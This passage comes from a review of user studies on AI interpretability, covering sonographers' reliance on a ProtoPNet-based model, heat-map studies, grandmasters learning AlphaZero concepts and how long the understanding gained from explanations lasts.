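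Participants tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations didn't let them reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A prototype network can produce a plausible comparison for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Colin and colleagues object that experiments of this kind simplify some explanations to make the task manageable. They argue that an explanation's complexity affects how useful it is, so removing it makes comparisons between methods unfair. Testing people on simplified explanations of a complicated prototype model would probably overstate how well they understand it.

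Nicolson studied professionals instead of online workers. Sonographers estimated gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the prediction of a model based on ProtoPNet, and finally with both its prediction and its explanation. This design separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation, but because the order was fixed, practice could also have affected the later estimates.

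Nicolson measured the error of the sonographers' estimates, their confidence, their stated trust in the model and how much they relied on it. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model predicts 220 and the sonographer changes the estimate to 215, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the sonographer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its prediction. Which weight is better depends on whether the sonographer's first estimate or the model's prediction was closer to the truth, so Nicolson also counted how often each sonographer relied on the model too much, too little or appropriately.

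The sonographers were split over whether the explanations were useful. Nicolson concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match how users make the decision themselves. For example, a sonographer who judges age by the size of the head may not know what to do with a claim that one patch of the image resembles a patch from another scan, even if the claim correctly describes the model's calculation.

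This complicates the advice to choose the explanation that most people prefer, because an average over the two groups would describe neither of them. It also means that evidence from online workers may not apply to experts, who have their own methods to compare with the model's. Experts may learn from the difference, as the grandmasters seem to have done, or they may stop trusting a model that is more accurate than they are.

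### What remains when the explanation is gone

People have gained lasting understanding if they can still apply what they learned after some time, without the explanation, to inputs unlike those they studied. Only Colin et al. and Schut et al. tested people on new examples after taking the explanation away. In the other studies, participants answered with the explanation in front of them or gave a rating after seeing it.

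Colin and colleagues tested people immediately after training, and the whole session took five to eight minutes. Participants could look back at their training examples during the test, because the researchers didn't want the results to depend on memory. This was sensible for comparing heat maps, but it means the results can't show what people remember. The test images came from the same two classes as the training images. A person who had learned that the network labels animals on snow as wolves would do well on them, but might not know how it would label a husky on a beach.

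The grandmasters had no solutions to look back at in the final phase, so their results are better evidence that they had learned something. But Schut and colleagues describe no later test, and the new puzzles exemplified the same concepts as the old ones. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time to study, and Schut and colleagues suggest that more time, or the chance to play moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, might deepen their understanding.

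None of these experiments tested whether people retained what they had learned from an explanation weeks later, or whether they could apply it to a different kind of input. A study that did both would need at least two comparison groups. One would see the same examples without explanations, to measure the effect of practice, and the other would see irrelevant explanations, to measure the effect of paying closer attention. Researchers would test everyone immediately afterward and again after a month, on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

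The test on unfamiliar images matters because people can remember a misleading explanation. Someone could remember for a year that playthings and roads explain "hockey arena", an explanation obtained with one probe dataset, and still predict the network's output badly on most pictures of hockey arenas. If an explanation holds only in one context, people have to remember the context too, and these experiments didn't test whether they do.

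For post-hoc explanations, there is good evidence that some heat maps help people predict a network's outputs for a few minutes, and tentative evidence that a few exceptional experts learned to apply concepts from a chess program. For models that are interpretable by design, there is good evidence that people predict a small linear model's outputs better when they can see its weights. This evidence doesn't establish that either kind of explanation produces lasting understanding, and no experiment described here compares how much people retain from the two. A readable model lets people check its reasoning, but whether they do so, and what they remember afterwards, has to be measured.
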